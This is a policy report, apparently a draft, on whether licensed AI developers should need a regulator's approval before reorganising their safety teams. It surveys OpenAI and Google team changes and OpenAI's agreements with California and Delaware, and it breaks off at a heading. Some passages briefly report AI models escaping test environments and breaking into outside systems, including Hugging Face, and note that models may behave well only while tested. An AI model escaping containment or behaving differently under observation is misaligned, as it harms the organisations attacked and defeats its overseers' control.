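# Regulatory approval for reorganising safety teams at licensed AI developers

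## Safety teams, licences and the question of approval

A government that licenses developers of advanced AI models could require them to get the regulator's approval before they disband, merge or shrink their safety teams. No government is publicly known to apply such a rule to AI developers, but some other licensed industries have similar rules. In the United States, for example, the operator of a nuclear power plant needs approval before it reduces certain commitments on quality assurance. It is hard to judge whether AI developers should face a similar rule without first knowing what their safety teams do and what a licence is.

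### What safety teams do

An AI developer trains a model, tests it, and then releases it to customers or uses it internally. Each stage carries risks, and developers assign some of their staff to control them. Any task that serves to control these risks is a safety function, whoever performs it. A safety team is a named group of staff to which the company has assigned one or more safety functions.

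One safety function is testing for dangerous capabilities. Staff ask a model to break into a simulated company network, say, or to help plan a biological attack, and they record how far it gets. The testing itself carries some risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases reported by Anthropic in which the developer's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Building the test environment properly and noticing when a model leaves it is therefore also a safety function.

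Alignment research is the attempt to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and to detect when it does not (a model may behave well only because it is being tested). Safeguards are the barriers around a finished model: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who has access. Monitoring starts once people are using the model, and covers misuse by customers and odd behaviour by the model. Someone also has to gather the evidence and advise the executives on whether to release, delay or restrict the model.

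A safety function can continue after the team that performed it is disbanded. Suppose a developer disbands a 40-person testing team and gives the tests to the engineers who build the product. Somebody still runs the tests, but how well depends on the engineers' skills and how much time they have. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and spread the work over other research groups, outsiders had difficulty telling what had been lost.

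The opposite case is harder to spot. The developer keeps the 40 testers, their manager and the team's name, but no longer gives them new models until a week before release. The organisation chart looks the same, but the testers can't finish in time to affect the decision. A developer might also pass the work to a contractor, or to AI agents that run many more tests with a few people supervising, so that headcount falls while testing increases. A rule that counted only teams or staff would therefore catch some harmless changes and miss some bad ones.

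Independence also matters, meaning that safety staff can report findings and delay work without being overruled by those responsible for cost, schedule or sales. A tester who now reports to the head of product may have the same skills and computers as before but find it much harder to say that a launch should wait.

### What a licence adds

A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. Some licences depend mainly on an entry test. A driver, for example, passes the examination once and does not have to retake it, barring offences or illness. A licence condition, by contrast, is a continuing duty, and a breach can lead to penalties, restrictions or loss of the licence. An entry test might require an AI developer to show that it can measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The matching condition would require the developer to keep that ability while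 it holds the licence.

A government can approve a product, as it does with a new medicine, or license the company that makes it. Approving one model would give a regulator little control over what the company does with its staff the following month. In this report, a licensed developer is a company that may build or release advanced models only while it holds a regulator's permission and meets the attached conditions.

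A regulator would care about a company's safety staff mostly because it cannot check everything itself. It sees a sample of test results and relies on the company to run the other tests, investigate odd results and report bad ones. A licence application would probably describe who does this work and who can stop a release. Once the regulator accepts the application, each statement in it about how the company will organise or perform safety work becomes a commitment. The regulator may also ask for an organisational baseline, which is a record of the structure, posts, skills and staff numbers that the company needs to stay safe. If the company then loses half of its testers, the licence is still in force but the description the regulator relied on is out of date.

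A reasonable argument against requiring approval is that the public needs safe models, so a regulator could test the models, punish failures and let managers organise their staff as they like. Managers know the company better than any official does, and a company that needs permission to reorganise may keep a bad structure because changing it is too much trouble. However, a weakened testing team may do no visible damage until it misses something, and by then millions of people may be using the model. The strength of this objection depends on whether reorganisations weaken safety, which should be settled by evidence.

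### Kinds of change and kinds of control

The same testing team of 40 can serve to fix the terms. Suppose that it reports directly to the chief executive.

| Change | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disbanding | The team ceases to exist, whether or not its functions continue elsewhere | 25 testers go to product groups and 15 leave the company |
| Merging | The team joins another under a single management | The testers become part of the product-quality department |
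| Shrinking | The team continues with fewer people or less of their time | The company cuts the team from 40 people to 24 |
| Moving | The team stays whole but gets a new place in the company | All 40 testers now report to the head of product |

One decision can do several of these at once. A merger often comes with job cuts and nearly always changes who some staff report to.

Suppose the company wants to merge the team into the product-quality department. Under a rule of prior notice, the company must tell the regulator before the change but does not need the regulator's agreement. The regulator can ask questions or send inspectors, but it needs some other power to stop the merger.

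An objection period gives the regulator a fixed time after notice in which it may stop the change. If the company gives notice on 1 January and the period is 60 days, it may go ahead on 2 March unless the regulator has objected. Prior approval means that the change may not take effect until the regulator has agreed, however long that takes. Both let the regulator refuse, but if it does not respond, perhaps because it is overworked, the change goes ahead under an objection period and is held up under prior approval.

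None of these replaces management of change, the company's own procedure for assessing, approving and reviewing a change before and after making it. A regulator that receives an application will mostly be reading what that procedure produced.

### Where licensing stands in December 2026

No US statute licenses AI developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models but does not require them to hold a licence. China requires a security assessment and a filing before some generative AI services open to the public, but this is a check on the service, not a company licence with conditions on safety staff.

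Licensing is an old proposal by the field's standards. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences as one way to make developers of the most capable models comply with safety standards. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also published a framework that included a licensing regime, but Congress enacted neither proposal.

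The United States instead has a series of executive actions. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on its abilities in cybersecurity, and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

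On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a wider release. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare.

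Conner had already made the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that a government that has pulled one company's models from the market hardly needs to give the next company an order. Part of this is inference, because OpenAI acknowledged the government's request, but the claim that the treatment of Anthropic made it hard to refuse is based on the timing. Still, the argument seems to describe fairly how releases worked that summer.

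It is not, however, a licence to which anyone could attach a condition about safety teams. The government looks at a model as it nears release, and the order contains nothing about how a developer organises its staff. The framework that followed might, but the administration has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. Conner worries that officials with unpublished criteria can favour one company and punish another, and they could do that as easily when approving a reorganisation as when reviewing a model. The safeguards proposed in the Center for American Progress article, which include mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, would be just as useful for reorganisations.

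A second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does reach inside the company. Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, it calls for controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The companies have therefore publicly promised to have something like a safety team. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, and Mascellino reports no duty to tell anyone before the team changes. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, protecting the internal team would be an obvious use for a licence condition.

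The most prominent current plan for legislation comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model, and that the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The plan would license outside testers but would not require developers to hold a licence.

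None of the five principles, as Stanton reports them, concerns the size or structure of a developer's safety teams. The proposal for embedded evaluators comes closest. They would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls, so they would probably notice if the testing team emptied out, but access alone would not let them stop it. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic looks narrower still. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it would reportedly have limited government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. A staff cut would rarely meet that test, even if it made a catastrophe more likely two years later.

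Of the other bills in circulation, those that the Congressional Research Service singled out in July deal with testing, assessment and transparency, none of which requires a licence. The states might act first. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, though neither state licenses developers. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws and, depending on its wording, could also block a state licence.

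Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton quotes one academic who expects them to try to regulate AI and expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Designing a licence for AI developers is therefore preparation for a future statute, which would also have to include any condition on safety teams.

### The question

Should a licensed AI developer need a regulator's approval before it disbands, merges or shrinks its safety teams? The same question applies to moving a team, since testers can lose their independence under a new reporting line even if no one loses their job.

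This report first describes how OpenAI, Google and other developers have changed their safety teams, and what the law already requires them to disclose or get approved in advance. It then examines the evidence on whether reorganisations and staff cuts weaken safety, because controlling harmless changes would burden developers without improving safety. Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain have applied rules of this kind for years, and refineries, airlines and banks work under looser or narrower ones. The report draws on that experience to choose between notice, an objection period and prior approval, to draft the licence condition, and to work out how a regulator should review applications and detect losses of safety capacity that no application covered.

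## How AI developers have reorganised their safety teams

Since 2024 OpenAI and Google have disbanded, merged or moved safety teams at least six times, and a seventh case is in dispute. Both companies made these decisions on their own authority. Most of the staff kept their jobs and much of the work continued under other managers, so people have mainly argued about whether they can do it as well in the new arrangement.

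### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team's task was to find ways of controlling future AI systems that are smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power because they test their ideas by running experiments on large models.

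Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, Leike resigned shortly afterwards, and by the end of the week OpenAI had dissolved the ten-month-old team. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), OpenAI said that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, instead of keeping it as a separate unit, to help the company reach its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, became scientific lead for alignment. The resignations explain when OpenAI dissolved the team better than why, since it could have appointed Schulman to run the existing team.

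Leike gave a different account. When he left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The AI newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much it delivered.

The pledge would have been hard to check in any case. Twenty per cent of the compute a company has on a given day is a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the company's compute grows. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, sets aside 20 for a safety team, and then expands to 500 units. The team now has only 4% of the total, even though the company has kept its pledge. A regulator that accepted such a pledge would need to know the amount of compute and the delivery date to enforce it.

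People working on long-term safety kept leaving OpenAI after the team was gone. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most tasks as well as people or better) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo said that the people who focused on the subject were "increasingly marginalized". If his estimate is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group, mostly through individual resignations that a rule covering only reorganisations would have missed.

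Soon after the dissolution, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. Its first members included several directors, among them Altman, and five senior employees. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of the five employees still held the same or similar jobs: Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Schulman had left for Anthropic in August 2024, three months after taking over the alignment work. The committee continued without Altman, with an outside director, Zico Kolter, as its chair.

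### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how well prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He wrote that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish, and that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI.

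Brundage disclosed that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that its staff were being "distributed among other teams". The only destination he named was the office of the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, which took over the team's economic research. Outsiders therefore could not tell who, if anyone, would now advise the executives on readiness.

Mission Alignment was a smaller team with a vaguer job. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had disbanded the team in the preceding weeks and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The company confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch, which covered the story the same day in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek,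 2026).

Descriptions of this team differ, so it is unclear whether it performed a safety function. Platformer described its purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That work may consist mostly of writing and talking to colleagues. Ropek quoted OpenAI's own description of work to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds more like alignment research. A licence condition on safety teams would probably cover alignment research but might not cover promoting the mission, so the regulator would have to find out what work the team's seven members did.

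There is little evidence that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment, although some reporters treated it as such. The new team was small, had a broader purpose, and began four months after the old one ended. The technical alignment work had gone to Schulman and the wider research groups, so the research organisation is the first place to look for what became of Superalignment's functions.

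### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 OpenAI changed the overall management of its safety teams. In the Wired article *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Zeff (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, had told staff he was leaving. His work had covered model alignment and testing for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, chief research officer, wrote to staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title changed from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

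Chen gave two reasons. The first was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The second, which he gave in a statement to Wired, was that safety staff should work closely with the people developing frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a serious argument for putting safety testers inside the research organisation, because they can do little if they see a model only a week before release. If they work with the researchers from the start of training, they may be able to change how the model is trained, and they will probably hear about odd results informally, well before anyone writes a report. Safety specialists also need access to unreleased models and to people who understand them, and both are easier to get from inside.

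TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* sets out the critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less structural independence than one that reports separately, and less leverage to delay or block a product. A vice-president responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them privately, whereas two executives might have had to argue the matter before someone more senior. Chen does not answer this objection, because involving people earlier does not give them the power to stop anything. But the critics do not really answer Chen either, because a team with a separate reporting line can still learn everything too late.

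How much independence the safety teams lost in the merger depends on where Heidecke reported before. TNW describes it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If that is right, the teams may already have been partly within research, and the merger changed less than the headlines suggested. Glaese's background is also somewhat reassuring, since she came to the new job as head of alignment rather than from sales or product management.

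The merger came in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Achiam had told colleagues a few days earlier that he, too, was leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports two more departures: Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, in August. It also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. One of Axios' sources called the wider run of executive exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That may be true of some of them, but the remark is weak evidence about the safety staff because it is anonymous and describes a group that also included the chief revenue officer.

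### Was Preparedness disbanded?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to find ways to limit those risks. Of the OpenAI teams described here, it was the most similar to the 40-person testing team in the earlier example, but what happened to it is the hardest to establish.

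OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders twice within a year. *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* (Palazzolo, July 2024) reported that the company had moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, then disclosed on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time.

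When Obsolete asked about Candela, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and distributed preparedness work across several teams that dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The spokesperson said OpenAI had moved governance decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee with a rotating chair, then Agarwal, and that one-year terms would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. OpenAI was already describing preparedness work as spread across teams more than a year before the dispute began.

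In February 2026 OpenAI put one person in charge of Preparedness again, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head. He was apparently still in the job at the time of the July merger, since Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI had a head of Preparedness.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving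 AI systems.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW and Engadget. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, now described as head of safety.

The two outlets then corrected their articles in different ways. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the original article and said that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change to the team. TNW kept its article and put OpenAI's denial above it. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed the assignment of biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. Engadget and TNW cannot both be completely right, because giving the work to existing teams is a bigger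 change than one manager leaving.

TNW's reading seems more careful. The spokesperson rejected the word "disbanded" but described something close to what the Financial Times had reported, with the work divided by subject among several leaders. Engadget gives no basis for its statement that nothing else changed. But if the work had been spread across teams since 2025, little beyond the top job may have changed in July, and "disbanded" would be too strong. OpenAI has not published the information needed to decide between the two readings, which is who belonged to the team in June, who they reported to in August, and whether they still worked as a unit.

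Both accounts agree on a smaller change. Until July, one person was assigned to look at all the catastrophic risks together. Afterwards, the most junior person who did so was Jain, who was also responsible for the rest of the safety work. The change could matter when risks combine, as when a model that is good at hacking is also good at improving its own code. It could equally be a sensible division of labour, since expertise in biology helps little in judging a cyberattack.

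According to press reports, OpenAI gave two kinds of reasons for the change. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's technical advances required more robust safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Chen had made the same argument in July. But the company also described the change as streamlining, in the months before a planned stock market listing and after Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Streamlining means doing less of something or doing it more cheaply, and a regulator would want to know which applied to the safety work.

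Critics took the second reason as the real one. Leike told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, much as he had written in 2024. CTech also cited an anonymous source who described growing anxiety among staff that the company was not paying enough attention. TNW, despite its critical headline, put the opposite case fairly well: a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and many security organisations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for that reason.

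TNW also raised the concern that decisions about dangerous models would now rest with senior people inside the teams shipping the product. OpenAI later said that all three leaders work under the head of safety, which weakens this concern. But under the July arrangement Jain reported to Glaese, so a warning about biological risk would still pass through an executive who was also responsible for research.

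In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. Someone was therefore still testing for dangerous capabilities, and someone with authority acted on the results, which suggests that the team's function continued after the team ended. The slowdown is weaker evidence that the new arrangement works, because it came within days or weeks of the change and the staff may have been using tests and thresholds the old team designed. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

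### Google moves its teams in, then out

Google's two reorganisations went in opposite directions. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the first to employees in April 2024, in *Building for our AI future*. He said the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models, so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai said the moves would make responsibility clearer and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

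The teams kept their staff and their subject, so this was a move in the sense defined earlier. It was also a small part of a much larger reorganisation, which Pichai presented as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. A company can have good safety reasons for one part of a reorganisation and purely commercial reasons for the rest. If a regulator has to approve the safety part, the company may have to delay the whole reorganisation or split it.

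Google made its second move two years later. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal first reported the move after seeing an internal email and discussions on a company message board. Blueprint for Free Speech summarised the Journal's findings in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

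Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, so they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The move could well improve coordination among those teams, but this reply does not address the staff's point about access to the developers, which Pichai had treated as important in 2024.

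The effect on independence is less clear than the staff's complaint suggests. A tester who moves from DeepMind to the global affairs division no longer works for the executive who has to ship Gemini, which might make it easier to report bad results. But the division deals with governments, and its managers have an interest in how a finding about biological weapons will look to a legislator. Even if they don't care about the launch schedule, they could press a researcher to soften or withhold a report. Google could help protect the team's independence by guaranteeing its access to new models and its right to report to someone outside the division. The published accounts mention no such guarantee.

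DeepMind's leadership had changed a few weeks earlier. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August that Demis Hassabis would give up day-to-day management of the laboratory and Koray Kavukcuoglu would run it, reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Neither message mentioned the responsibility team, so there is no good reason to say that the leadership change caused the team's move.

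OpenAI's mergers and Google's moves show why it is hard to judge a reorganisation by the company's stated reasons. Both companies moved safety staff closer to the model builders in 2024, and OpenAI did so again in 2026. Each time, the company called the change an improvement. Google later moved safety staff away from the model builders and called that an improvement too. Any of these claims may be correct, since the best place for a team depends on its work. A regulator would learn more by asking which models the staff will be able to test, how early, and who can overrule them.

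### Counting and sorting the cases

News reports differ on how many safety teams OpenAI has dissolved. In July 2026 TNW listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August it left out Mission Alignment and called Preparedness the third. First-hand evidence supports a count of three, with a fourth, Preparedness, in dispute. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would no longer keep Superalignment as a separate team, Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness, and OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had reassigned the Mission Alignment staff. The July merger does not add to the count, because the safety teams continued under a new vice-president.

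In the table, "emptied by departures" means that people left a group faster than the company replaced them, whether or not anyone decided to shrink it. None of the cases is an announced programme of job cuts in a safety team, so they show little about how a company would defend one. The last column shows how each change became public. Google's 2024 move is the only one that outsiders learned of through a company announcement.

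| Type of change | Case | What happened to the people and the work | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbanded | OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; remaining staff joined other research groups; Schulman took over alignment | Bloomberg report, with a statement from OpenAI |
| Disbanded | OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Leader resigned; economic research went to the chief economist, other staff to various teams | Announcement by the departing leader |
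| Disbanded | OpenAI Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Seven staff went to other teams; leader became chief futurist and left in July | Platformer report, which OpenAI confirmed |
| Disputed: disbanded, or only lost its head | OpenAI Preparedness, July 2026 | Leaders for separate subjects report to the head of safety; former head took a narrower role | Financial Times report, which OpenAI denied in part |
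| Merged | OpenAI safety and research, July 2026 | Safety teams continued under a vice-president for both; head of safety systems left | Wired report based on a staff memo |
| Moved | Google Responsible AI teams, April 2024 | Teams went from Google Research to DeepMind | Note to staff, which Google published |
| Moved | Google AI responsibility team, September 2026 | About 90 people assigned to global affairs; Google refused some requests to stay in DeepMind | Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email |
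| Emptied by departures | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety, by August 2024 | Fell from about 30 to about 16, by Kokotajlo's estimate | Interview with a former employee |

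## What AI developers must already disclose or get approved

Outsiders learned of most of these reorganisations from journalists or departing staff, partly because the law requires developers to disclose so little. In California, New York and the European Union, developers of frontier models do not need a public authority's approval to change a safety team, and they rarely have to announce the change in advance. Some rules do govern how developers are run internally, and the most detailed of these comes from charity law and applies only to OpenAI.

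### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and American states supervise what nonprofits do with their assets. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on terms set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between his office and OpenAI. Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had produced concessions on safety, charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in California.

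Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests, when they deal with safety and security. A director who voted to shrink a testing team purely to save money might breach this rule. But companies seldom ask their boards to vote on merging two departments, so the rule may never apply.

Paragraph 9 concerns the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that OpenAI set up after it dissolved Superalignment. It makes the committee part of the nonprofit, not of the company that builds the models, and confirms that the committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and release of models. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general the contract and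 any material amendment to it, but this requirement does not let Bonta's office block an amendment.

The approval right arguably covers the merger of a testing team, because who tests a model, and under whose management, is part of a company's safety practice. However, paragraph 9 also ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring. The committee was then known mainly for reviewing model releases, and when OpenAI spread its preparedness work over several teams in early 2025, nobody reported that the committee had approved it. The contract would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. Even if the right does cover such a merger, the approval would come from directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit, not from the state.

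The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Paragraph 10 lets him attend the company's board meetings as an observer and entitles him to all the information its directors receive, including any additional safety information. He would therefore hear about a reorganisation if the directors did.

Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This requirement is weak because the paragraph doesn't specify how many days in advance the notice must be given.

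The duty also depends on the committee's authority, which can stay the same while the staff who support it change. If OpenAI split up the team that writes the risk assessments the committee reads, the committee could still halt a release, but with less thorough reports it might not see a reason to. A lawyer could argue that this materially changes the committee's authority, but the argument seems weak because authority normally means having a power, whether or not one has the information to use it well.

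Paragraph 19 is firmer. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

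Paragraph 20 makes this notice hard to evade. A notice that lacks any of the material facts does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. If OpenAI files at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026, the period runs from Monday 7 December and the nonprofit may consent on 28 December. The attorney general may hire experts to study the change and charge the nonprofit for his reasonable direct costs. A licence condition could copy the rule on incomplete notices and the power to hire experts and recover costs, since a regulator will often have neither the facts nor enough AI specialists of its own.

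Paragraph 19 does not provide for a refusal, so Bonta's office would have to use its general powers over charities or go to court to block a change. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", which suggests that the office expects to reach a view on each notice. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Dissolving a staff team appears to fall outside these notice duties, because it does not change the company's owner, mission, charter or address, or the committee's formal powers. OpenAI must therefore tell the state before it moves its head office to Nevada, but not before it breaks up the group that tests whether its models could help with biological weapons. Bonta could not easily claim that OpenAI had an unwritten duty to consult him, because under paragraph 25 the document contains the whole agreement. After signing, OpenAI disbanded Mission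 Alignment and merged its safety teams under a research executive, and the press reports of those changes mention no notice to either state.

The memorandum gives the state and the nonprofit some looser ways to track what happens to safety staff. Under paragraph 18, OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must provide timely information about its operations. An official could ask about the testing team at a meeting, but if OpenAI merged that team into another a week later, the change would be nearly three months old by the next meeting.

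Paragraph 13 may be more useful because it requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could in principle ask for six testers from a disbanded team to work for it directly. That would preserve some of the team's function however the company reorganised, but only if the nonprofit made the request.

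### Delaware's terms and the committee's missing staff

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a parallel Statement of No Objection. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the terms match California's on the committee's place in the nonprofit, its power to halt releases and its chair. They also entitle Jennings to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

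Those words probably don't cover the July 2026 merger of the safety teams, because corporate governance usually means boards, shareholders and charters, not departments. The Delaware statement also appears to be narrower than the press release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that follows OpenAI's compliance, compared the two states' terms paragraph by paragraph. In its comparison, Delaware's notice duty covers the same changes as California's, except for moving a headquarters. That duty probably wouldn't cover a staff reorganisation either.

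The coalition's September 2026 review found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone assigned to help the committee oversee the company, even though it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

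If the coalition is right, the committee depends almost entirely on the teams it oversees and would have nobody of its own to notice if the testers lost their access to new models. Its membership also isn't very independent, because as of September every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

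However, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance, so it does use its powers over releases. Not For Private Gain, which opposed much of the restructuring, infers the lack of staff from OpenAI's silence. It rates OpenAI only as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to supply resources, which seems fair because the contract governing those resources is secret.

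### State laws on frontier models

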